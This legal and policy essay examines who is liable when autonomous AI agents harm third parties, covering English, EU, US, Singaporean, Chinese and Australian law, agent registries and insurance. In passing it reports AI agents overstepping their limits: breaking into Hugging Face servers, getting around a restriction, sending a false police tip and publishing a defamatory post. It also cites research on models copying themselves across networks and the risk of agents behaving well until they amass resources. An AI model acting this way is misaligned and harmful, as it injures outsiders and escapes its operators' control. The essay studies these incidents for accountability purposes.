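There are reasons to limit the duty to report. If operators had to report every odd request, they would bury website owners in notices, and a victim with an unfixed security flaw may not want anyone to publish it. Operators could avoid most of these problems by privately telling the victim about any unauthorised entry, false report or measurable loss. The message should identify the operator and give the times of the agent's activity, so that the victim can check its own records.

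### Operators who did not build the model

The Hugging Face lawsuits avoid a dispute that most victims will face, over whether the developer or the deployer is at fault. LASST could describe OpenAI as both "the developer and deployer" of the agents, so it did not have to work out whether a bad model or bad supervision caused the attack. If the shop owner's agent broke into the rival's server, the shop owner could blame the developer, who could in turn blame the shop owner's instructions. Section 1714.46 covers both and lets each offer evidence of the other's fault.

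An ordinary operator also has much less information than OpenAI, which could search its agents' reasoning and reconstruct events over several weeks. A shop that rents an agent may see only a list of completed tasks, while the company hosting the agent holds the detailed logs. A court could fairly expect that company to watch for break-ins and warn both the shop and the victim. The shop should still read the alerts it receives and limit what the agent can reach.

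Some of the facts against OpenAI would not apply to a typical small business, which would use a released model with its safeguards on, would not ask the agent to hack anything, and would have made no public promises about containment. It would also be hard to describe one runaway buying agent as a public nuisance. A business that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, or runs hundreds of agents without supervision, would be closer to OpenAI's position.

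The restart on 7 July is the part of the case most applicable to other operators, because it involved nothing specific to an AI laboratory. An operator who learns that an agent has got around one restriction has reason to expect it to try others, and should find out why before running it again. The shop owner could also give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as stopping and reporting when it cannot find stock at the right price. OpenAI identified the lack of such an option as one cause of the attack. Adding this instruction takes almost no effort, but an agent may ignore it, so the shop owner would still need a limit that the software enforces.

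## Laws and official statements on operator liability, 2025 and 2026

The lawsuits against OpenAI will test Californian law, but a court in London or Singapore would start from different rules. In 2025 and 2026, several governments and official bodies considered who should pay when an AI system harms a third party. Most left operators under ordinary negligence law. Where legislators have adopted or proposed strict liability, it falls mainly on developers.

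### The United Kingdom

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026. The statement, by Lavy, Munden and four colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

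The drafters thought it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer (here, the operator) or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. They added that much depends on the system's abilities, its autonomy, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the passage.

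Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this in the discussion of causation, where a court asks whether a later event breaks the link between a careless act and the harm. A criminal's decision to stab someone usually breaks the link to the company that made the knife. An agent's decision looks similar, but nobody can sue the agent, so treating its decision as a break could leave the victim without a defendant. The drafters' answer removes the defence that the agent's decision broke the link. This is not strict liability, though it sounds close to it out of context, because the victim still has to prove that the operator owed a duty of care and was careless.

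APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, warned during the consultation that such a break would create a "justice gap". The final wording closes most of that gap, but not for victims of unforeseeable acts.

Pinsent Masons reasonably concludes that a developer's risk grows with the autonomy of its system, but the passage covers operators equally, and they are usually better placed to supervise an agent from day to day. Freshfields also reports that careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than makers of general-purpose models, who can't foresee every use. In the marketplace example, the shop owner would therefore be a more natural defendant than the company that trained the underlying model.

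The drafters still held that nobody can be vicariously liable for software, but according to Mishcon de Reya, they added an exception of sorts after the consultation. An employer has a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, and a hospital has one to treat its patients safely. If either uses an AI system to carry out that duty and the system fails, the employer or hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose the system carefully. The exception does not help strangers such as the rival seller.

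The drafters also endorsed a more generous approach to causation that could matter when several operators' agents combine to cause harm. Suppose five shops' agents each use 30% of a marketplace server's capacity at the same moment and crash it. Any four would have been enough, so each owner can say the server would have crashed without their agent. English courts can instead ask whether each careless owner "materially contributed" to the damage. They already do this in some industrial disease and medical cases, and the drafters saw no reason in principle not to do it for AI.

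An operator is less likely to be liable when an outsider tricks its agent. The drafters thought a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman notes that a developer who creates a "source of danger" could also be liable. An operator that had ignored reports that strangers could hijack its agent would find it hard to rely on the general rule.

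Liability for defamation depends on whether someone participated in or authorised the publication. Mishcon de Reya lists two facts that make this more likely: a person reviewed the AI's output before publication, or a business deployed the AI to publish statements to the public. Neither applies to the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, who was apparently a hobbyist and did not read its posts. But the operator had told the agent to blog, which looks like authorisation. Courts should give that instruction more weight than the lack of review.

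Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* applies the statement to the Hugging Face break-in and predicts that English judges will reject the argument that "the AI did it". They would then reach much the same result as California's section 1714.46 by applying ordinary principles. Strict product liability is narrower, because it mainly covers AI built into physical products. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether to extend it to software. The rule on purely financial loss would still be an obstacle to recovering the rival's $5,000 computing bill.

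### The directive the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have left each country's fault-based law in place but made fault easier to prove. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, the proposal covered damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one, and was a response to victims' difficulty in gathering evidence.

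The draft offered claimants two kinds of help:

- **Disclosure.** A court could order the developer or operator of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.
- **Causation.** If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the breach had led to the output. The link had to be reasonably likely, and the defendant could disprove it.

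The second presumption applied to ordinary systems only when a court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove. It applied to people who used AI for personal purposes only if they had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to set conditions that they were required and able to set.

In the marketplace example, a weak check would have prevented only 40% of floods, so a rival that had to prove causation would lose. Under the presumption, the shop owner would have had to show that the flood would probably have happened anyway. An owner with good test data could have shown this, but few small businesses have such data. The rival would still have needed a law that required the check.

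The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it that October. People harmed by an operator's carelessness must therefore still rely on the national rules about evidence and proof in the 27 member states. Before the withdrawal, Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, had designed a way for companies to assess their own liability risk under the directive.

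### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU kept its other reform, the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. According to Solicitors Journal, software and AI systems now count as products whether or not they come inside a device.

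The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness or have a contract with the manufacturer. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. An operator's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the operator later.

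The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that developers should bear more liability than operators because developers know how they trained and tested a system. That is a good reason to hold developers liable for defects, but it does little to justify excusing operators, who may be the only ones who know what instructions and passwords the agent received.

An operator who only runs someone else's agent is not a manufacturer under the directive. A business can become one by building an agent for its own use, or by substantially modifying an existing product and putting it into service. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model could count as a substantial modification. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it does not cover many volunteers who write agent software.

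The directive's list of losses excludes most of the harms that agents have so far caused in shared spaces.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner used it only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner used it for professional purposes |
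| A computing bill or lost sales | No |
| Loss of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |
| Any loss that a company suffers | No, because only people can claim |

If a defective agent wiped a stranger's family photographs from a shared folder, the stranger could claim the restoration cost from the developer. Hugging Face could not use the directive to claim for its servers or its staff's time, and the rival seller could not use it to claim for its computing bill.

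### Operators under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties directly on operators. Article 26 requires those who use high-risk systems in their work to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. They must suspend a system that presents a serious risk, tell the developer and the authorities, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

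The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would help more victims if they covered more agents. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but a shop's buying agent would not normally qualify. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the duties, until December 2027 for most high-risk systems. The Act does not entitle victims to damages, but a national court could treat a breach as evidence of carelessness. In Germany, victims can recover even purely financial loss when someone breaks a statute meant to protect them, but the courts have not yet decided which parts of the AI Act count as such statutes.

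The Commission can act sooner against the largest developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break their duties. For the most capable models, those duties include managing systemic and cybersecurity risks. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

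The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption protects both companies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The companies can argue that no real-world test took place because they meant to test in a closed environment, and the Commission can reply that the agents' acts had real victims.

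For an unreleased model, the Act's text favors the companies' argument, because it defines a real-world test as one set up to gather data outside a laboratory. The exemption is much weaker protection for a model already on sale, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even a large fine would not compensate Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems the agents entered.

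### The American bills

On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would amend the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking statute.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains why that statute fits agents badly. One provision punishes someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. The firm suggests that a claimant might argue that running a very capable model on a dangerous task was reckless, but the claimant must still show that the entry was intentional, because recklessness in that provision concerns the damage. No court has decided whose intention counts when an AI system breaks in.

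The bill would set separate standards for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

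Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the operator's standard differently, as "reckless deployment". The difference matters to a victim because an operator who saw a serious risk and ignored it would be reckless, but might not have known that any damage would follow. If the bill requires knowledge, an operator who never reads the agent's logs will be safer than one who does. A developer could not avoid liability this way, because its liability would depend on what it should have known.

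Either version would deal only with hacking. The shop owner's flood of offers broke into nothing, and neither did the false post about Shambaugh.

Two other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act in October that would help third parties sue when an agent causes harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

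Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. The act's text, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". That definition could cover both the rival's bill and Shambaugh's reputation, which makes it broader than the European directive.

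The same text defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a product for their own use or someone else's. A business that substantially modified its agent could therefore count as a developer. The word "owns" might also cover a business that bought an agent outright, but most operators only have a licence to use the software.

Other senators were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers in September. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode section 1714.46, Californian victims could lose their protection against the autonomy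 defence without gaining a federal claim.

### The White House and the courts

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This principle concerns developers and doesn't settle what share of liability operators bear. In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair the harm, but the warning doesn't give victims a right to sue.

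President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, deals more directly with operators. Forkast reports that it tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use agents to access data unlawfully. This covers criminals who send agents to steal data, but does little about operators whose agents break in without being told to. Forkast also reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed in September to apply the state's law on aiding and abetting crimes to developers and deployers of autonomous systems.

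Relying on lawsuits works only if existing law gives victims a claim. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable. This is most plausible for crimes that require intent. Victims can still sue for damages in negligence, but Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, victims must prove that testing, release, monitoring or safeguards were careless, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

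Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already support claims, but he wanted Congress to do more. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, and making both strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths linked to such incidents. Serious injuries and deaths are a sensible place to begin with strict liability, because the harm is grave and courts already compensate it. Negligence law would still cover the financial losses from most agent incidents.

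None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Accounts differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill had reached the Senate in October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse reported only that they planned to. The CLAIM Act was a draft, and the AI LEAD Act had been before the Senate for more than a year. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists as S. 5051, dates from 21 July. Its name is similar, but its full title refers to access and "nondiscriminatory transfer", not liability.

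Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto those bills.

### Asia and Australia

Singapore has no special liability rule for agents. Its discussion paper of May 2026, which examined the case of Alice and the hacked cloud company, reached no firm conclusions. According to Solicitors Journal, some contributors liked strict liability because it would make compensation more certain for victims, while others objected that it would discourage people from using agents and treat careful and careless operators alike. A separate government framework for agentic AI, published in January, advises organisations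 to limit what their agents can access and to decide which steps need human approval. The framework is voluntary, but a court could use it to judge what a careful operator would have done.

Hong Kong's regulators have been firmer with financial companies. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority tells banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". They are accountable to the regulator, and a third party who loses money still needs grounds for a claim in private law.

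Chinese law also bases liability on fault unless a statute sets a stricter rule. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied this principle, found in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, in a case about a chatbot that had given a user false information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. In a ruling that became public in January 2026, the court held that the promise did not bind the developer, because an AI system is not a legal person. It treated the chatbot as a service, so strict product liability did not apply, and found that the developer had taken reasonable care. The case concerned a developer and its own user, but the same article would govern a third party's claim against an operator.

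Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law instead of passing the mandatory AI safeguards it had considered. The first step in its official guidance for businesses is to decide who is accountable for each AI system. Like Singapore's framework, the guidance does not create a legal claim for victims.

Australian negligence law may nevertheless be more favourable to the rival seller than English or Californian law. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak, so neighbouring growers lost their sales there although their crops were healthy. The High Court let them claim this purely financial loss, largely because the company could have foreseen harm to a limited group of growers who had no way to protect themselves. The sellers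 who deal with one buying agent are also a limited group. But the rival could easily have capped its own agent's spending, so a court might well decide that the rival did not need the law's protection.

### Who would be liable under each approach

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Losses covered | Does it reach operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English law, as the Taskforce states it | Operator, developer or both | Negligence | Injury and property damage, but seldom purely financial loss | Yes |
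| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | National fault rules, with easier proof | Whatever national law covers | Yes, with protection for personal users |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Producers, and some sellers and importers | Strict liability for defects | Injury, and damage to people's non-professional property and data | Only if they build an agent or substantially modify one |
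| EU AI Act | Developers and operators, to regulators | Breach of a specific duty | None, because it provides fines and not damages | Yes, mainly for high-risk uses at work |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US, announced) | Operator and developer | Knowledge or recklessness for operators; close to negligence for developers | Damage or loss from hacking | Yes |
| CLAIM Act (US, draft) | Developer | Strict liability | Harm that agents cause to third parties | Apparently not |
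| AI LEAD Act (US, introduced) | Developer, broadly defined | Product liability | Injury, property damage, and financial, reputational and mental harm | If they alter the product, and perhaps if they own it |
| Singapore's existing law | Operator, developer or both | Negligence | Losses for which a court recognises a duty of care | Yes |
| China's Civil Code | Whoever was at fault | Fault, unless a statute is stricter | Harm to a person's legal rights and interests | Yes |
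| Australia's existing law | Operator, developer or both | Negligence | Injury, property damage and some purely financial loss | Yes |

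## Proposals to register and insure agents

Most of these laws and bills do little for a victim who cannot find the operator, or who finds one with no money. Registration would address the first problem and compulsory insurance the second.

An operator can already give an agent a signed identifier, but this is voluntary and often doesn't include the operator's real name. A registration law would require the operator to enrol the agent in an agent registry, a record that links identifiers to responsible persons, before using it, and would penalise anyone who ran an unregistered agent. In the marketplace example, the rival seller could look up the registration number on the flood of offers and learn that the shop owner is responsible for the agent, but would still have to prove that the shop owner owed it the $5,000.

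### Identifying the human and identifying the agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI system's acts to a human, from thick identity, which makes it possible to tell agents apart and recognise the same agent over time. They define an agent as any collection of models, copies and stored memories that acts together towards a fairly stable set of goals.

A single agent is hard to identify. One agent may start many copies of itself and bring in models from other companies. Its operator may replace the model, the instructions and the memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Two copies can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

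Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity by imagining a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Holding only Walmart liable would prevent few such crimes, because the company can rarely foresee them, while the employee knows the plan and can easily abandon it. They think operators will often be in Walmart's position, so the law will need penalties that affect the agent directly.

A victim seeking compensation mainly needs thin identity. Thick identity could help prove that an agent had caused trouble before, like a record of a dog's earlier bites, but complaints filed under the operator's name would often work just as well.

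### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If the shop owner set one up to buy stock, it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner registers the A-corp, discloses who owns it and puts money into it.
2. The owner gives a managing agent the A-corp's master key, a digital credential.
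3. The manager gives other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or marketplace checks an agent's permission against the registry before dealing with it.
5. Anything an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own act.

The A-corp could not avoid liability by arguing that a junior agent had acted outside the scope of its role, because the law would not recognise any separate agent inside it.

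Nobody would have to count the agents either. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to end up acting as one coherent agent, because AI systems need money and computing power to achieve anything. In their example, an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another agent, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, offers to help. The first agent would be unwise to hand over the master key, but it might let the second agent book a car to the airport. A-corps that shared control carelessly would run out of money and close.

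This prediction is the weakest part of the proposal. It depends on agents judging fairly well what will help or harm their goals, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to get answers they already had. Arbel and colleagues reply to a related objection, that they treat software as if it had human feelings. They say a penalty can work on an agent that doesn't feel fear, as long as the agent acts to protect its resources. This answers that objection, but an agent can still misjudge how to do that.

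Another objection is that an agent might behave well until it had enough resources to do serious damage. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have their own reasons to resist a dangerous one. Seizure would not help much if the damage exceeded the assets. Arbel and colleagues also address the fear that A-corps would control much of the economy, replying that governments could tax and license them while humans kept the vote.

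### Why enrolment would have to be compulsory

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough operators would register voluntarily. A marketplace can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but someone hit by an AI-driven vehicle or shown in a fake video never chose to deal with the agent. Some agents would present false credentials. Some buyers and platforms would prefer not to know who they were dealing with, because the deal was illegal or because checking costs money and drives customers away.

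Under the A-corp proposal, agents taking economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and businesses dealing with them would have to check those credentials. Possible penalties include joint liability for businesses that fail to check, exclusion from banking and payment services, and criminal charges for false credentials. A narrower version would cover only fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

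The duty to check registration is the most useful part for third parties. The rival seller cannot make a stranger register an agent, but the marketplace can refuse an unregistered agent's offers before they reach anyone.

### Limited liability and the victim's loss

The owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had put into it. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly as a reward for registering. They also point out that owners would remain liable for wrongs they directed and for their own carelessness in creating a harmful system. If owners abuse the corporate form, they add, courts can "pierce the veil" and make them pay the company's debts.

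If the shop owner's A-corp holds $1,000, the rival could collect only that much, just as it could from an electronic person with the same fund. Limited liability weakens the incentive to take care, since a rich owner with only $1,000 at stake has the same reason to skip the $2 check as a poor one. The owner could also withdraw the profits every month. Courts can reverse transfers meant to keep money from creditors, but the victim has to discover and prove them.

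Veil piercing, in which a court holds a company's owners personally liable for its debts, is an unreliable remedy. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York cab injured a pedestrian. Carlton had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that few assets and minimal insurance were not enough to make him personally liable. It said legislators should raise the minimum if they thought it was too low.

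Whether A-corps would help the rival depends on the law they replaced. Under ordinary negligence, a careful shop owner owes nothing even if the agent behaves badly, so an A-corp liable for its agents would give the rival $1,000 it could not otherwise get. If the law instead held operators liable for their agents as employers are for their employees, the rival could collect the full $5,000 from a solvent owner, and an A-corp's limited liability would cost the rival $4,000.

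The shop owner can already limit their liability by running an agent through an ordinary limited company, so the A-corp would not introduce that protection. Its clearest benefit to victims is the public record of who owns it. Requiring a minimum level of capital or insurance would do far more to get victims paid.

### Registration as a condition of doing business

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes compulsory registration for agents without making them legal persons. It compares agents to companies, vehicles and ships on international voyages, all of which must be registered to operate. Registration does not prevent every accident, but it ensures that someone identifiable is responsible for the harm.

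The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would require every agent doing anything consequential to have a registry entry tied to a legal person and to digital documents setting out the agent's authority. Software would check those documents before the agent acted, and would block an unauthorised act or refer it to a human. An independent registrar would run the registry so that nobody had to rely on operators' claims about their own agents.

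The paper argues for registering agents at their creation, because a later entry would not show who had authorised earlier acts. It also cites Anthropic research on AI models that copy themselves between computers. In a simplified test that made breaking in trivial, an openly available model reached all eight computers on a network in four out of five trials. A registry could make it harder for such an agent to buy computing power or sell its work, provided that the businesses it approached checked for registration, but it could not stop the agent from breaking into a computer.

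The paper acknowledges that the scheme's benefit depends on the share of agents registered, but it gives no evidence of how many operators would comply. A government adopting the scheme would also, at first, need the company that developed the scheme's technical protocols to specify and certify them.

No country yet seems to require ordinary agents to be registered. The closest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to register high-risk systems in a database. The database records each system and its developer, but not the individual agents operators run.

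China issued guidelines on agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines provide for government filing and product recalls in high-risk fields such as health care, and let low-risk fields regulate themselves. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* adds that the authorities plan a national platform that would give agents digital IDs. Because the platform is only planned, no one has to enrol yet.

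The most developed American proposal is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would create what his office (2026) calls an FTC registry for trusted agents. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Anyone who offers an agent, or runs one only for personal use, would have to register with the FTC before the agent used the special interfaces that these platforms would have to provide. The FTC could let them register by vouching for themselves, and could later remove those whose agents broke the rules. Platforms could refuse access to unregistered agents.

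The draft protects the agent's user much better than it protects anyone else. An agent must not cause its user foreseeable harm, but the draft states no matching duty to strangers. Users, platforms and agents could complain to the FTC, but an outsider has no clear right to. Tech Policy Press describes the bill as consumer protection for online shopping. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the version introduced in July does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. It also does not deal with agents that control a user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

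Two other bills concern identification more than liability. The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost, *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, 2026).

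### Cars, drones and domain names

Motor vehicle registration works well because a car without plates is easy to spot and cameras can read plates automatically. In a 2023 roadside survey, the British government estimated that only 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, a rough measure of how many keepers neglect their duties under the system. A registered keeper must also tell the police who was driving, so the register is useful even when someone else was. A similar duty would require a registered operator to say who had instructed an agent.

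Insurance is harder to enforce than license plates. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that 15.4% of drivers in the United States were uninsured in 2023, although almost every state requires insurance. Britain compares its vehicle register with a database of insurance policies and can fine the keepers of cars that appear only in the register. Insurers there also pay for a fund that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

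Drones resemble AI agents in that the operator may be out of sight. American law requires most drone owners to register, and since March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration has fully enforced its Remote ID rule, which requires a drone to broadcast an identifying number, its own position and the position of its controls. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner.

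The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in June 2024 that many police forces knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was working on a tool to give them registration details but had no timetable. There seems to be no reliable national figure for compliance, partly because the broadcast has a short range and often nobody records it. Agent identifiers would fail in the same way if marketplaces did not log them.

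Domain name registration shows how a register of agents could fill with inaccurate details. Rules set by the nonprofit ICANN require website owners to give contact details to the company that registers their domain. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office estimated that 5.14% of domain names had obviously false details in at least one required field. A 2010 study for ICANN applied a much stricter test, which included confirming the owner's name and address, and found only 23% of records fully accurate. The companies that collected the details competed on price, so they had little reason to check them.

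After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, ICANN let these companies hide owners' details from the public. In 2021 the consultancy Interisle estimated that the public records did not identify 86.5% of owners, up from 24% before the change.

Daniel Balsam won a judgment of more than $1.1 million over 1,125 spam emails advertising a website, but the site's operator had hidden its name through a privacy service offered by the domain registrar Tucows. ICANN's standard terms made anyone who registered a domain name for someone else liable for its misuse unless they promptly identified the real user. In *Balsam v. Tucows* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Balsam could not enforce that term because the contract excluded claims by outsiders. An agent registration law could avoid this result by giving victims who have evidence of harm a statutory right to the name of the agent's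 operator.

| Registry | Evidence on compliance | What helped | What hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | About 1.3% of British traffic untaxed; 15.4% of American drivers uninsured | Visible plates, automatic checks, a duty to name the driver | Insurance can lapse while the plates stay on |
| Drones | No reliable national figure | Cheap registration and a broadcast identifier | Few people recorded the broadcasts, and police could not easily look up owners |
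| Domain names | 23% of records fully accurate on a strict test in 2010 | A domain does not work without some registration | Little checking, hidden names, no right for victims to enforce the rules |

An unregistered AI agent is harder to spot than a car without plates, because it can pass for a human visitor. Registration would therefore work best at businesses that already verify customers, such as payment services and large marketplaces, and would work badly on small forums that let anyone post.

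### How premiums could reward care

Compulsory insurance would help people harmed by agents whose operators cannot pay damages. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that developers or deployers be required to carry it, as most drivers are. They expect insurers to charge less to those who meet safety standards, as motor insurers do for careful drivers.

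The marketplace figures show when this works. Suppose a task is worth $4 to the shop owner, who is strictly liable and must insure fully. As before, a $2 check cuts the expected harm from $5 to $1, so the task is worth doing with the check. The table excludes the insurer's own costs and profit.

| Premium per task | Owner's gain without the check | Owner's gain with the check | The owner's best choice |
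|---|---|---|---|
| $5 unchecked, $1 checked | −$1 | $1 | Run with the check |
| $3 for everyone | $1 | −$1 | Run without the check |
| $5 for everyone | −$1 | −$3 | Do not run |

The owner does the check only if the insurer can tell whether it happened and adjusts the premium. With a flat premium of $3, owners skip the check and the insurer loses $2 per task. If the insurer then raises the premium to $5, owners give up a task that a careful owner could have run at a profit. An insurer would therefore want access to the agent's logs, or a software-enforced limit on the agent's offers.

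Liability insurance pays only what the operator legally owes, so the insurer won't compensate the rival for a purely financial loss if a court refuses to. Compulsory insurance also needs rules to protect victims like Burger, the customer injured outside a pub, when no valid policy covers the claim. British law makes motor insurers pay many injured people even when the driver has broken the terms of the policy, and the insurer can then claim the money back from the driver.

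### What insurers excluded and offered

Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover some harm by agents. In 2025 insurers began to write exclusions for AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management policies that removes cover for almost any claim connected with AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. One of them removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for claims such as defamation, which would still leave a business uninsured for an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh.

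Specialist cover appeared at the same time. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies that cover losses, including legal claims, when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policies. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and testing. That approach could tie premiums to how careful an operator is. But businesses that buy such a policy voluntarily are probably more careful than average, and the operators most likely to leave victims unpaid are the least likely to buy one.

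Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving together. Weil and colleagues point out that a few companies supply the models behind many agents, so a fault in one model could cause losses across all the agents that use it. In November 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not absorb thousands of claims caused by one developer's mistake. Weil and colleagues warn that the largest AI disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than the market can insure.

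Everyday harms are also difficult to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from. Companies' incident reports describe what their agents did, but seldom what it cost the victims. Laboratory studies such as *Agents of Chaos* do not estimate how often failures happen.

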